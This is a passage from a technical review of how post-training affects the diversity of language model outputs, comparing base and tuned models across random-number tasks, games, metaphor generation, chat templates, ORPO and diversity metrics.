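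Fortier and colleagues found a similar pattern in two sizes each of Tulu 3 and Olmo 3. They sampled 50 answers to each of the 100 prompts from *Artificial Hivemind* after every training stage. After SFT, the mean similarity of the answers was already above 0.7 for most prompts, and DPO and RLVR raised it only modestly. Most of the similarity was therefore present before preference tuning, but without base-model scores on the same prompts, we can't tell how much of it SFT caused.

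### Tasks with a known right distribution

For a few tasks, mathematics determines how varied the answers should be, so a tuned model can be compared with that standard instead of with the base model. If someone asks for a random integer from 0 to 10, for example, each number should appear equally often. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, used such tasks to test Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters. They compared each base model with Meta's assistant and with three stages of Tulu 3 (after SFT, after DPO and after the full recipe).

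Each model produced 1,500 valid numbers. The tuned models strongly favoured 7, and their chi-squared distance from a uniform distribution was roughly ten times the base model's or more. Meta's assistant answered 7 most of the time. The base models also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin, so tuning seems to have exaggerated an existing preference.

The results were less clear when West and Potts asked for ten numbers at once. A random source would have an average chi-squared value of about 10. At 8B, the base model (13.9) was closer to uniform than the tuned models (52 to 129), but at 70B, all three Tulu models (18 to 23) were closer than the base model (29).

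However, the tuned models did this partly by avoiding repeats. Ten random draws from eleven numbers contain about three repeats on average, and only one sequence in 650 contains none. The most common number of repeats in a sequence was three for the base models and zero for every tuned model. A model can therefore produce each number equally often without choosing randomly.

West and Potts also tested the models in games where predictable players lose. Each model played 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against a program that read the model's next-move probabilities and chose the best reply. In a second game, the model picked a hiding place and the program searched the place the model was most likely to pick. The table shows the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

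| Player | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu after SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu after DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Meta's assistant | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

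The base models did best in both games, though they were still well short of random play. SFT hurt the Tulu models' performance more than DPO did in hide and seek, but DPO hurt it more in rock-paper-scissors. The tuned models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, a pattern that West and Potts compare to human overconfidence.

These results are strong evidence that tuning made Llama 3.1 worse at being unpredictable on request. They are weaker evidence about everyday writing, because a model that always picks 7 when asked for a random number could still produce many different plots. Most open-ended tasks have no ideal distribution to test against.

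West and Potts held poetry contests with human judges on four topics. Each contest had five four-line poems from the 70B base model, five from Meta's assistant and five from the full Tulu model. Judges compared pairs of poems for originality, pleasantness or overall preference. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics, which would happen by chance about once in 81 attempts if the three models were equally original. But it never won on pleasantness, and it won on overall preference only once. Each contest was decided by the single best poem, so the results don't show how much one model's poems differed from each other.

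Other questions have many correct answers but no correct frequency for each. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) uses the range of valid answers, explanations and lines of reasoning as the reference. In the two domains tested, leading models often repeated a small set of standard answers when many others were valid. This shows that a model leaves out correct answers, but not whether post-training removed them.

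### One model and many people

People seem a natural standard for questions of opinion or taste. But sampling one model many times is different from asking many people once.

Suppose people in two towns each choose red or blue for their town hall, and the two colours are 100 units apart on some scale of colour difference. In the first town, half the people always choose red and half always choose blue. In the second, everyone picks at random each time. If a researcher asks each person once, two people's answers are 50 apart on average in both towns. Asking everyone twice shows that only the first town has people with different settled views, because a person's two answers are 0 apart there and 50 apart on average in the second town.

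A model that receives the same prompt each time resembles the second town, because all its answers come from one distribution. It could match the town's overall vote without representing any individual. Its answers could also vary less than a crowd's but as much as any one person's. The homogenization gap, which compares a model's answers with those of different people, can't distinguish these cases.

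The fair comparison depends on the purpose. To test whether a model can reproduce survey results, a researcher can compare single answers from people with an equal number from the model. To study individuals, the researcher should have each simulated person and each real person answer more than once. To find out whether a model is more repetitive than one author, the researcher needs several stories by the same author. Even then, the comparison is imperfect because the author remembers the earlier stories, while a model in a new conversation doesn't.

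Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, asked for two answers from each individual. In the human data they used, people chose the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation", and later chose again. Murthy and colleagues simulated 150 individuals with each model. In some runs they varied the text before the question, for example by describing a person's age, home and job. In others they changed only the temperature.

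The score compares the distance between an individual's two colours with the average distance between different individuals' colours. Humans scored 15.82, and no model scored as high. Models with preference tuning generally scored the same as or lower than their counterparts without it.

The score has a flaw, at least in the form in which the paper prints it:

score = average over individuals of |distance between own answers − distance between individuals| / √2

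In the first town, which has two settled camps, everyone contributes |0 − 50|/√2, or about 35. In the second, where everyone picks at random, a person's two answers are either 0 or 100 apart, so everyone contributes |0 − 50|/√2 or |100 − 50|/√2, which are both about 35. The formula therefore gives the two towns the same score. Averaging people's own distances before subtracting would fix this, since the second town would then score 0. Because the formula doesn't separate the two cases, the lower scores after preference tuning could reflect less random variation, fewer distinct viewpoints, or both.

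A second experiment gives better evidence on viewpoints. Murthy and colleagues asked people and models which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third, then used a clustering model to estimate the probability that a population held more than one concept of each. For people, it averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most models were well below the human averages, though a few without preference tuning reached them. Preference tuning lowered the estimate by 0.079 on average.

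Yet two simulated individuals agreed with each other no more often than two real people did. The simulated answers varied but rarely formed groups with distinct views, so these populations were more like the second town than the first.

The comparison with people is also imperfect because people clicked on one of 88 colour samples, while the models wrote a colour code. The human data came from participants in the United States or from researchers based there, so data from another population might give a different standard. All the models had seven billion parameters.

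The study by Murthy and colleagues can't show the effect of post-training as a whole, because they excluded the only base model, Llama 2, from both experiments after it gave too many invalid answers. In the colour experiment they also excluded an instruction-tuned model, which left three complete pairs of models. Openchat, one of the models used as a reference, had already undergone some reinforcement learning.

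### Web pages as a reference

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) compared the range of claims people get from asking a model with the range they get from searching the web. They gave 27 models 200 prompts on each of 155 topics, and used the top 40 Google results for each topic as the reference. Another model split the text into separate claims, and a classifier grouped claims with the same meaning. Their diversity score is the effective number of different claims.

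Drawing equal numbers of claims would not have made the comparison fair. A sample of 1,000 claims may include nearly everything that a repetitive model has to offer, but only part of what a more varied source contains. Wright and colleagues therefore estimated each sample's coverage, which is the probability that the next claim would belong to a group already in the sample:

coverage = 1 − (f₁/n) · (n − 1)f₁ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)

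Here n is the number of claims, f₁ is the number of groups with one claim, and f₂ is the number with two. A sample of 1,000 claims has 95% coverage if 50 groups have one claim and 50 have two, but 60% coverage if 400 groups have one claim and 100 have two. Wright and colleagues reduced the better-covered samples until their coverage matched that of the sample with the lowest coverage.

After this adjustment, the search results contained 3,110 effective claims per topic on average. GPT-5, the most diverse model, had 2,621, so search was 18.7% more diverse. The true gap is probably larger, because the search results often had lower coverage than the level to which the models' samples were reduced.

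The gap between models and search has narrowed over time. Newer releases were generally more diverse than older ones of similar size, except in the Qwen family, and the largest gains came with Gemma 3 and GPT-5. In the similarity scores from *Artificial Hivemind*, however, repetition rose in more model lines than it fell in. The two studies measure different things, since a model can state more facts about a topic while still giving similar answers to any one prompt. Giving models passages from search results also increased diversity, adding about 660 effective claims to an average of 940.

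Comparing a model with search results is useful for someone choosing a source of information, but it is a poor way to judge post-training. Wright and colleagues tested no base models. Their search results also combine the work of many writers, and few people read 40 pages on a topic. The diversity score doesn't account for accuracy, so a false claim adds as much diversity as a true one.

### Matched or recommended settings

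Sampling settings can change the result whichever model is used as the reference. Researchers can give every model the same temperature, which helps isolate what tuning changed in the model, or use each developer's recommended setting, which is closer to what users see. Karouzos and colleagues used identical settings, which made the Olmo 3 base model's outputs somewhat less diverse than they would be at its recommended settings, so the study slightly understates the gap that someone would see when running the base model as its developers intended.

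Mixing the two approaches can reverse a ranking. Suppose a base model answers "rose" 60% of the time and gives each of five other flowers 8% of the time, while its tuned version answers "rose" 90% of the time and gives each of the others 2%. At temperature 1, the base model has 3.7 effective answers and the tuned model has 1.6. If only the tuned model's temperature is raised to 2, its effective answers rise to 3.9 and it looks more diverse than the base model, which would have 5.4 at that temperature.

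A higher temperature also produces more errors, which is why effective semantic diversity fell at both the lowest and highest temperatures when the Llama 3.1 models in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* wrote programs. A comparison at a single temperature could therefore measure one model near its peak and another well past it. It's safer to test a range of temperatures and compare the models' best scores, or to compare their diversity at equal quality.

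West and Potts checked whether temperature alone explained their random-number results. For each tuned 8B model, they tried temperatures from 1 to 3 and chose the lowest at which its next-token entropy at least matched the base model's. The tuned models' numbers were still less uniform than the base model's. Much of the extra randomness seems to have produced invalid outputs rather than a more even spread over the eleven numbers.

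Top-p sampling can widen the gap in diversity between models. With top-p at 0.9, a model that gives 20 flowers a 5% chance each keeps 18 of them, while a model that answers "rose" 92% of the time loses every alternative. Fortier et al. and Wright et al. both used this cut-off, so rare answers their models could give may never have appeared. West and Potts used the full distribution for their games.

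The format of the prompt is harder to match. West and Potts gave base models plain text and tuned models their official chat templates. Meta's assistant also received an instruction describing it as an expert at following human instructions, and the wording for the base models sometimes differed slightly. Each model had a format that suited it, but part of the measured difference could come from the format rather than the tuning. Running the tuned model in both formats would help show how much of it does.

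### Choosing a reference

| Reference | Question it answers | Fair pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | What did post-training as a whole change? | The same task in a format each model can handle, at matched and at recommended settings |
| SFT model | What did preference tuning and later stages change? | The same prompts, chat template and settings |
| Known ideal distribution | Does the model vary its answers as the task requires? | Many samples without a top-p cut-off, with invalid answers reported |
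| All valid answers | How many of the correct options does the model offer? | Repeated answers that someone has checked for correctness |
| Many people | Does the model represent the range of views in a group? | Equal numbers of single answers, or several answers from each real and simulated person |
| Web search results | Would a reader find a wider range of claims by searching? | Samples with equal coverage on the same topics |

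## Is the narrowness already in the base model?

When a tuned model gives much the same answer fifty times, tuning may have taught it that answer or steered it towards one it had favoured since pretraining. In their August 2026 paper, Fortier and colleagues argue that the preferences come from pretraining and that SFT reveals and strengthens them. They conclude that changing post-training alone may not restore variety.

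### How much similarity exists after SFT

The table gives the scores behind Fortier and colleagues' finding that Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 already give similar answers after SFT. Each score is the mean cosine similarity over 100 prompts. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows the fraction of the post-SFT distance between answers that the later stages removed.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR | Distance removed after SFT |
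|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 | 20% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 | 13% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 | 34% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 | 31% |

Nearly the same prompts gave the most uniform answers after SFT, DPO and RLVR (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99 between consecutive stages). The later stages therefore made answers more similar in general, rather than making them repetitive on a new set of prompts.

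Fortier and colleagues call the later increases modest and say that answers after SFT read as paraphrases of one another. This fits Olmo 3 better than Tulu 3, whose later training stages removed about a third of the distance that remained between answers after SFT. The 8B Tulu model's answers also had a similarity of 0.706 after SFT, about the level Schaeffer and colleagues found between answers that expressed different ideas. In Fortier and colleagues' sample answers, all four models compared time to a river at all three stages, but when asked for three instrumental pieces for a rainy night, the four SFT models named twelve different pieces.

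### Thirty metaphors on other topics

Scores that begin after SFT can't show what SFT contributed. To find out, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on a training set small enough to control. They took 950 examples from LIMA, a collection of general prompts and answers with no requests for metaphors, and added 30 metaphors in the form "[topic] is a [image]", which they generated with Claude. None of the metaphors was about the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope), and none used the images they expected the model to favour.

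The tuned model wrote 100 metaphors on each topic at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. One image was clearly the most common for four topics: a river for time, a photograph for nostalgia, a shadow for doubt and a map for language. The metaphors for hope were more varied. On average, the most common image for a topic appeared in 39% of outputs. Without the top-p cut-off, this fell to 30%, but the most common images stayed the same. They also stayed largely the same when the format changed to "Like [image], [topic] is", though the outputs were less concentrated.

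Since the training examples never linked time to rivers, the model must have learned that link in pretraining. This is good evidence that the favourite images come from pretraining, but not of how strongly the base model favoured them. Suppose a base model compares time to a river 10% of the time and to each of 90 other images 1% of the time. If tuning sharpened the whole distribution as much as halving the temperature does, the river's share would rise to 53%, so tuning would have created most of the narrowness even though the favourite came from pretraining.

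Such sharpening is plausible here because the selected model was trained for 14 passes over data with one target answer per prompt. Measuring it would require the base model's output distribution in a comparable context.

### Adding one example

Fortier and colleagues next tested whether SFT could change the favourites. They trained four new models, each with one metaphor per test topic added to the SFT data, and used a different kind of image for each model. For three of the models, they used the images that had ranked first, second and sixth, respectively, in the previous experiment. For the fourth, they used implausible food images, such as time as a sandwich and nostalgia as a cupcake. Each added example used the exact test prompt as its instruction, which made the answer as easy as possible to recall.

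When the added example used the favourite image, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of outputs, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth-ranked image, that image appeared in only 1% to 12%. The food images did not carry over to the outputs at all.

These runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. A repeat that updated all the weights gave similar results. The starting shares in the table are calculated from the changes that Fortier and colleagues report.

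| Topic and favourite image | No example on the topic | One example using the favourite | One example using a food image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time: river | 57% | 90% | 39% |
| Nostalgia: photograph | 79% | 75% | 32% |
| Doubt: shadow | 20% | 39% | 16% |
| Language: map | 31% | 59% | 18% |
| Hope: seed | 30% | 60% | 26% |

Adding the food images had an effect even though none of them appeared in the outputs. After the model trained on the cupcake metaphor, the photograph's share of outputs for nostalgia fell from 79% to 32%. Random variation among 100 outputs can't explain a fall that large, although a second training run might give a different result. The drop was much smaller in the LoRA runs, where the average share of the favourites fell from 39% to 32%. The paper doesn't report which images replaced the photograph, so it's unclear whether the outputs became more varied overall. Even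 so, an unusual example can make a favourite less common without the model copying the example, which complicates the suggestion that more diverse tuning data might not help.

The model could also learn an implausible image if it saw the image often enough. It began to use the sandwich metaphor when Fortier and colleagues repeated it five to seven times in a training set of about a thousand examples, which is less than 1% of the set. Their claim that SFT data cannot introduce convergence therefore holds only when the data contains very few copies of an image. They reply that even one copy is a generous test, because many answers on which models converge never appear in the tuning data. But SFT sets for real assistants can contain millions of answers, often from a few teacher models, and a teacher that often produces the same image could add it many times.

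### Starting a base model's answer like an assistant's

In the final set of experiments, Fortier and colleagues tested only the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B, using three kinds of prompt. The plain prompt was "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", with the topic changed as needed. The assistant-style prompt added "Sure! Happy to help." before the plain prompt. The few-shot prompt began with a list of three familiar metaphors, such as life as a journey.

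With the plain prompt, the metaphors varied in both content and form. Llama compared time to things as different as a rubber band and a worm, and described nostalgia as the smell of vanilla in a grandmother's kitchen. The assistant-style opening produced the most similar outputs in all three models. The table shows each model's most common image with that opening.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
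|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% |
| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% |
| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% |

This shows that a base model can repeat itself much as an assistant does. But Llama's 87% for rivers is the highest figure in the table. One image accounts for at least half the outputs in only five of the fifteen cases, and three of those are about time, a topic Schaeffer and colleagues found unusually narrow. Fortier and colleagues point out that outputs in the less concentrated cases can still share a theme, since light, candle and lighthouse are closely related images for hope.

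The examples in a few-shot prompt also changed how much the outputs converged. After three common metaphors (a rollercoaster, a drug and a storm), 82% of Llama's metaphors for time used a river and 17% a thief. After three less conventional ones (a library, a garden and a kettle), the river's share fell to 27%, and 71% of the outputs used other images, 26 in all. When the examples came from nature, the model used images such as mist, seeds and fog.

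A base model should continue a list of clichés with another cliché. A cheerful offer of help may also make a conventional answer more likely. The experiments therefore show that the base model has learned when to use stock metaphors and can write less predictable ones in other contexts.

### Narrowing through opening words

*How Alignment Shrinks the Generative Horizon* (Yang and Holtzman, 2025), an early version of the branching-factor study by Yang, Li and Holtzman, reported a branching factor of about 12 for the Llama 3 70B base model and 1.2 for its tuned version. At those rates, the base model would have about 1,700 plausible ways to write the next three tokens, and the tuned version would have fewer than two.

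Yang and Holtzman suggested that tuning mainly teaches a model to begin with words such as "Sure", which lead to predictable text that the base model could already write. To test this, they had the 70B base model write most of each answer, but the tuned 8B model supplied one word whenever the base model's most likely next token had a low probability. Most of these words came early in the answer. With them, the base model's branching factor fell faster than when it wrote every word itself. The fall was slower on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, than on general instructions. They show these changes only in charts, and the figures of 12 and 1.2 describe the effect of tuning, not of the added words.

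In a revised version of the paper, the researchers replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a model's output with random tokens and let the model continue. In both base and tuned models, the branching factor jumped, then generally fell as the model added its own text. Some narrowing during an answer is therefore normal for any language model. The jump also suggests that unexpected text does not in itself make a base model more predictable, so the tuned model's words must have had some other effect.

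But those words could have changed the content of the answers as well as the style, because the tuned model supplied them exactly where the base model was least certain. If the base model spreads its probability across ten images for time and the tuned model writes "river", the rest of the sentence will be easier to predict. To isolate the effect of style, one could insert only a fixed opening such as "Sure!" and let the base model generate the rest.

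Base models' outputs aren't always diverse. On science and maths questions at temperature 0.6, Yang and Holtzman measured a branching factor of 1.31 for the 70B base model and 1.28 for the tuned one. The gap between base and tuned models can nearly disappear when the task and sampling settings leave little choice.

### Does a narrow region mean a narrow model?

A base model that narrows after "Sure! Happy to help." may rarely write those words. Its overall distribution depends on how often it enters that kind of context:

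P(river) = w · a + (1 − w) · b

Here w is the probability that the model starts like an assistant, a is the river's share when it does, and b is the river's share when it doesn't. Suppose w is 5%, a is 87% and b is 10%. Only the figure for a comes from an experiment. The river's overall share is then about 14%. If tuning makes the model start like an assistant every time, the share rises to 87%, even though a and b haven't changed.

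In this example, the narrow region existed before tuning, but the model as a whole was not narrow. Post-training would reduce the variety that a user sees when asking for ten metaphors. It is therefore misleading to say that post-training "revealed" the model's narrowness, although the word is accurate for the region.

Tuning can also change which image dominates. When the Llama base model was given the assistant-style opening, its most common image matched the fine-tuned model's for time and doubt, but not for the other three topics. For nostalgia, the base model's most common image was a time machine, in 30% of outputs, while the model with all its weights fine-tuned used a photograph in 79%.

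Olmo 3 7B gives another sign of this. Its base model compared time to a thief in 85% of outputs with the assistant-style opening, but the paper's single sample from each of the three tuned stages compares it to a river. If the tuned models still used the thief 85% of the time, the chance of getting a river in all three samples would be at most 0.3%. The prompts differ slightly, so some of the change may come from the wording. Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model may hold several sets of preferences and that different prompts or tuning data bring out different ones. Their evidence supports this better than the stronger claim that tuning reveals a single narrowness.

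The ranking used to choose the added examples has a related problem, because it came from a model that had already gone through SFT. In that model, "thief" ranked sixth among metaphors for time. In the base model, when the prompt was a list of common metaphors, it was a clear second at 17%. Adding a thief example to the SFT data raised its share to no more than 12%. So how easily an image spreads may depend on preferences that SFT has already rearranged, as well as those from pretraining.

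*The Alignment Tax* (2026), by contrast, attributes the narrowness to tuning and rules out pretraining. It compares the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 TruthfulQA questions, with ten answers per question at temperature 1. When answers were grouped by shared wording, the base model averaged 9.26 groups per question and the tuned model averaged 3.58. All ten answers fell into one group on 1% of questions for the base model and 28.5% for the tuned model.

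This shows a large change after tuning, but Fortier and colleagues would also expect a large change if tuning brings out a hidden preference. The measure could also miss the kind of sameness they study. Two answers count as similar only if they share at least 40% of their two-word sequences. "Time is a river that carries us along" and "Time is a river carving canyons" share only three of nine, so they would count as different despite using the same image. According to the paper, the base model's varied answers were meaningful, but that judgement comes from reading samples, not from a systematic test.

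The base model may determine which answers a model could come to favour, but other tuning experiments suggest that tuning data affects how strongly those answers dominate. The Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3 came from the same base model but lost variety at different stages, and Instruct's broader SFT data restored some of what Think's had removed. Samuel and colleagues also made finished assistants more varied by changing which answers they paired for DPO.

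Fortier and colleagues acknowledge that they tested metaphors on only five topics, fine-tuned a single 8B model, and did not study the pretraining data directly. In a preliminary analysis, the frequency of phrases in pretraining text did not by itself predict which images the models would produce most often, so the mechanism is unknown.

The narrowness in recent base models may also come partly from the tuning of earlier models, since pretraining data can include text that tuned models wrote. Fortier and colleagues raise a version of this idea for Qwen3, which needed less prompting to converge, perhaps because it was trained on more text resembling assistant answers.

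### An experiment to separate the explanations

A cleaner test would vary pretraining and fine-tuning independently. Researchers could pretrain small models on two versions of a text collection written before AI assistants became common. One version would keep its comparisons of time to a river, and the other would change the river to a loom. They would then fine-tune copies of each model on each of two datasets. The first dataset would contain metaphors but none about time, and the second would add many answers from a teacher model that compares time to a staircase.

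| Tuning data | Prediction if tuning only reveals | Prediction if tuning creates |
|---|---|---|
| No metaphors about time | River or loom, depending on pretraining, about as common as before tuning | River or loom, but much more common than before tuning |
| Many staircase metaphors | River and loom remain the favourites | Staircase becomes the favourite in both models |

The baseline matters as much as the favourite image. Researchers would need to sample each base model after an assistant-style opening and after many natural lead-ins to a metaphor, such as lines from essays, poems and conversations. They could then report how often each image appears overall and in each context. If the tuned model used the river as often as the base model did after the assistant-style opening, but far more often than the base model did overall, tuning would mainly have changed which context the model writes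 in. If the tuned model used the river more often than the base model did in either case, tuning would also have made the model narrower within the assistant-style context.

Each combination would need several training runs with different random seeds, because two images that start out almost equally likely could switch rank by chance. A smaller experiment could use an existing base model and vary only the fine-tuning data. It would still show how much fine-tuning narrows the outputs, but not whether the base model's original preference came from human writing or from earlier assistants.

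## How do the prompt and its context change the result?

A tuned model can give similar answers each time to one prompt and varied answers to another. "Write a story" leaves the setting, characters and plot open, so the model can repeat the same few choices for all three. "Write a story about two brothers who inherit a broken ferry" fixes some of these choices for both base and tuned models.

### Details in the request

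Extra details in a prompt leave fewer valid answers, so they should usually lower the diversity of both the base model and its tuned version. Their effect on the gap between the two is harder to predict. Suppose a base model is equally likely to use any of ten settings, with six equally likely plots for each, which makes 60 possible stories. Its tuned version uses two settings with three plots for each, which makes six stories, a tenth as many. If the prompt fixes the setting, the base model has six possible stories left and the tuned model has three, so the ratio drops from ten to two.

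A detail in the prompt can also make a tuned model's outputs more varied. If nine in ten of its stories are about a lighthouse keeper, a request for a story about a tax inspector on Mars rules out that default, and the model may have no equally strong default to replace it.

None of the before-and-after comparisons described so far added detail to a request while keeping the task the same, but comparing different tasks gives a hint. In Olmo 3 Instruct, the embedding distance between answers fell by 0.34 on story prompts and by only 0.09 on GSM8K's maths problems, which leave much less choice. The proportional falls were similar, at 63% and 55%. A reader who saw only the absolute falls could conclude that a tighter prompt protects variety, when the maths answers varied less to begin with.

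A looser prompt doesn't guarantee variety either. The assistants that Jiang and colleagues surveyed gave only slightly less similar answers to prompts that a rater thought allowed more than 20 reasonable answers. A direct test would give a base model and its tuned version the same request at several levels of detail, and compare their diversity as both a ratio and an absolute difference.

### Narrow for each prompt, varied across prompts

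When people supply their own details, much of the variety they see comes from the prompts. A model can lose diversity in its answers to a single prompt while its answers to different prompts stay as varied as before or become more varied. Kirk and colleagues found only a small loss of diversity across different prompts, and in a comparison of two tuning methods, the two kinds of diversity changed in opposite directions.

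Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, introduced a method that combines SFT and preference tuning in one stage. It adds a penalty to the usual SFT loss:

loss = SFT loss + λ · log(1 + 1/OR)

OR is the odds of the preferred answer divided by the odds of the rejected one. The odds of an answer are P/(1 − P), where P is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. If P is 0.5 for both answers, OR is 1 and the logarithmic penalty is 0.69. If P falls to 0.2 for the rejected answer, OR rises to 4 and the penalty falls to 0.22. The coefficient λ sets the weight of this penalty.

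The team trained Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, and Llama 2 7B with ORPO, and compared them with versions trained with SFT and then DPO. Each model gave five answers to each of 160 AlpacaEval questions at temperature 1. The table converts their similarity scores into cosine distances, so higher values mean more diverse answers.

| Model | Per-input distance | Across-input distance |
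|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, SFT and DPO | 0.199 | 0.398 |
| Phi-2, ORPO | 0.109 | 0.483 |
| Llama 2, SFT and DPO | 0.111 | 0.434 |
| Llama 2, ORPO | 0.099 | 0.491 |

Phi-2's answers to the same question were 45% closer together when it was trained with ORPO rather than DPO, while its answers to different questions were 21% further apart. Hong and colleagues infer that ORPO makes answers more specific to the instruction. Compared with DPO, ORPO would give less variety to someone who asked the same question five times, but more variety across 160 people who asked different questions.

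The difference could also come from answer quality. On AlpacaEval, the ORPO version of Phi-2 won 72% of comparisons with text-davinci-003, and the DPO version won 51%. In the team's controlled setting, Llama 2's outputs after SFT and DPO were too poor to evaluate on that benchmark. Muddled answers can differ from one another on the same question and still share stock phrases across questions, which would produce the same pattern. Without scores for the base or SFT models, the comparison can't show a loss from tuning.

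### The chat template

*The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the chat template around a request makes answers more alike. Five tuned models, from the Llama, Tulu, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families, received the same instructions with the full template and without any formatting. On six tasks, the models wrote ten answers to each of 512 prompts at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. The table averages the embedding distances over the five models.

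| Task | With template | Bare instruction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from given words (CommonGen) | 0.268 | 0.293 | +9% |
| Explanations (ELI5) | 0.203 | 0.288 | +42% |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 0.223 | 0.329 | +48% |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 0.378 | 0.481 | +27% |
| Short stories (ROCStory) | 0.246 | 0.431 | +75% |
| Story endings (Story Cloze) | 0.245 | 0.403 | +65% |

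The template made the least difference on CommonGen, where the prompt supplies words such as "hay", "eat" and "horse" that determine much of the content.

In three further tasks, models generated news items, travel recommendations and book recommendations. In one example, headlines written with the template were overwhelmingly about science, while the bare instruction also produced sport, health and politics. Yun and colleagues scored these tasks by what they call normalized entropy. That measure can't exceed 1, but they report values as high as 4.8, so the direction of the differences is more useful than their size. Over all nine tasks, the bare instruction gave the higher score in 41 of 45 comparisons.

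They also tested two intermediate formats on three of the models. One kept the template's layout but replaced its special markers with meaningless ones, and the other used only the plain words "user" and "assistant". Both produced less variety than the bare instruction. A dialogue format can therefore narrow the answers even without the markers from training, much as an assistant-style opening did for Fortier and colleagues' base models. Raising the temperature increased diversity in both formats, but by less with the template.

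A bare instruction may also make a tuned model behave more like its base model, including its failures. We can check this using results from Yun and colleagues, who fine-tuned the Llama 3.2 3B base model on the Tulu 3 SFT data in different formats. The distances below are averages over the six tasks in the previous table.

| Training format | Test format | Embedding distance | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
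| No tuning | – | – | 18% | 26% |
| Template | Template | 0.417 | 31% | 39% |
| Template | Bare | 0.520 | 16% | 24% |
| Bare | Bare | 0.507 | 31% | 44% |

Without its template, the second model followed instructions and solved maths problems slightly less often than the untuned model, so some of its extra variety probably came from answers that ignored the request. The last row is better evidence that the template matters, since the model trained on bare instructions was 22% more diverse than the template model and followed instructions just as well.

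That advantage was small on two of the story tasks, however. Training without the template raised diversity by only 9% on ROCStory and 4% on Story Cloze, while removing the template from the prompts of the model trained with it raised diversity by 30% and 21%. On those tasks, much of the apparent gain from a bare prompt may come from using a format the model wasn't trained for. Each format also had only one training run.

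The format can therefore account for part of the gap when only the tuned models receive a template, as in West and Potts's tests.

### What counts as a different answer

Someone who wants jokes can use a second one with a new punchline, but if a model gives two different dates of birth for the same person, at least one is wrong. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) divides requests into eight types and defines a meaningful difference for each. The last column shows how many of GPT-4o's five answers, generated separately at temperature 1, differed in that sense.

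| Type of request | Meaningful difference | Distinct answers out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One right answer | None wanted, the answer should stay the same | 2.11 |
| Several right answers | Another correct answer | 1.50 |
| Random choice | Another option | 3.14 |
| Problem with one solution | Another method | 1.27 |
| Practical or design problem | Another solution or method | 1.30 |
| Factual overview | Another factual perspective | 1.13 |
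| Creative writing | Other creative elements, such as tone, genre or theme | 1.40 |
| Advice or opinion | Another viewpoint | 1.19 |

GPT-4o gave more distinct answers to questions with one right answer than to creative requests. Nearly all the questions with one right answer came from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be hard for leading models, so the variation was mostly guessing. A diversity score averaged over all eight types of prompt would count this guessing in the model's favor.

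Variety can also be misleading where it is welcome. On problems with one solution, Mistral 7B used an average of 4.4 different methods in five attempts at temperature 1, while GPT-4o used 1.3. But Mistral solved fewer than one in ten of the MATH-500 problems that make up most of these problems, so many of its methods must have failed.

To count distinct answers, Jain and colleagues had three language models judge every pair using the definition for that type of request. Answers that a judge called equivalent went into the same group, and the score is the number of groups. If a judge matches the first answer with the second and the second with the third, all three count as one, even if it rated the first and third as different. One mistaken match can therefore merge two groups.

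To check the judges, 11 people labelled 105 pairs of GPT-4o answers without seeing the definitions. The correlation with the majority label was 0.90 to 0.94 for the three judges, 0.78 for embedding distance and 0.63 for vocabulary. The judges' advantage is less clear within creative writing, where they ranged from 0.67 to 0.87 and embedding distance reached 0.79. That comparison used only 15 pairs, and people agreed with one another less often on creative writing than on any other type of request.

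Jain and colleagues also tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct further with DPO and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares rewards within a group of answers. The number of distinct answers didn't collapse and sometimes rose. But Meta had already post-trained this model, so the experiment couldn't measure any diversity lost at that earlier stage.

### Asking for variety

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to be creative. Yun and colleagues added such a request to the full template for a three-billion-parameter Llama model and compared the result with a bare instruction. The request recovered only 9% to 18% of the difference in embedding distance on the three story tasks. It recovered more on explanations (69%), factual questions (50%) and CommonGen (97%), but it reduced the variety of book recommendations by more than half.

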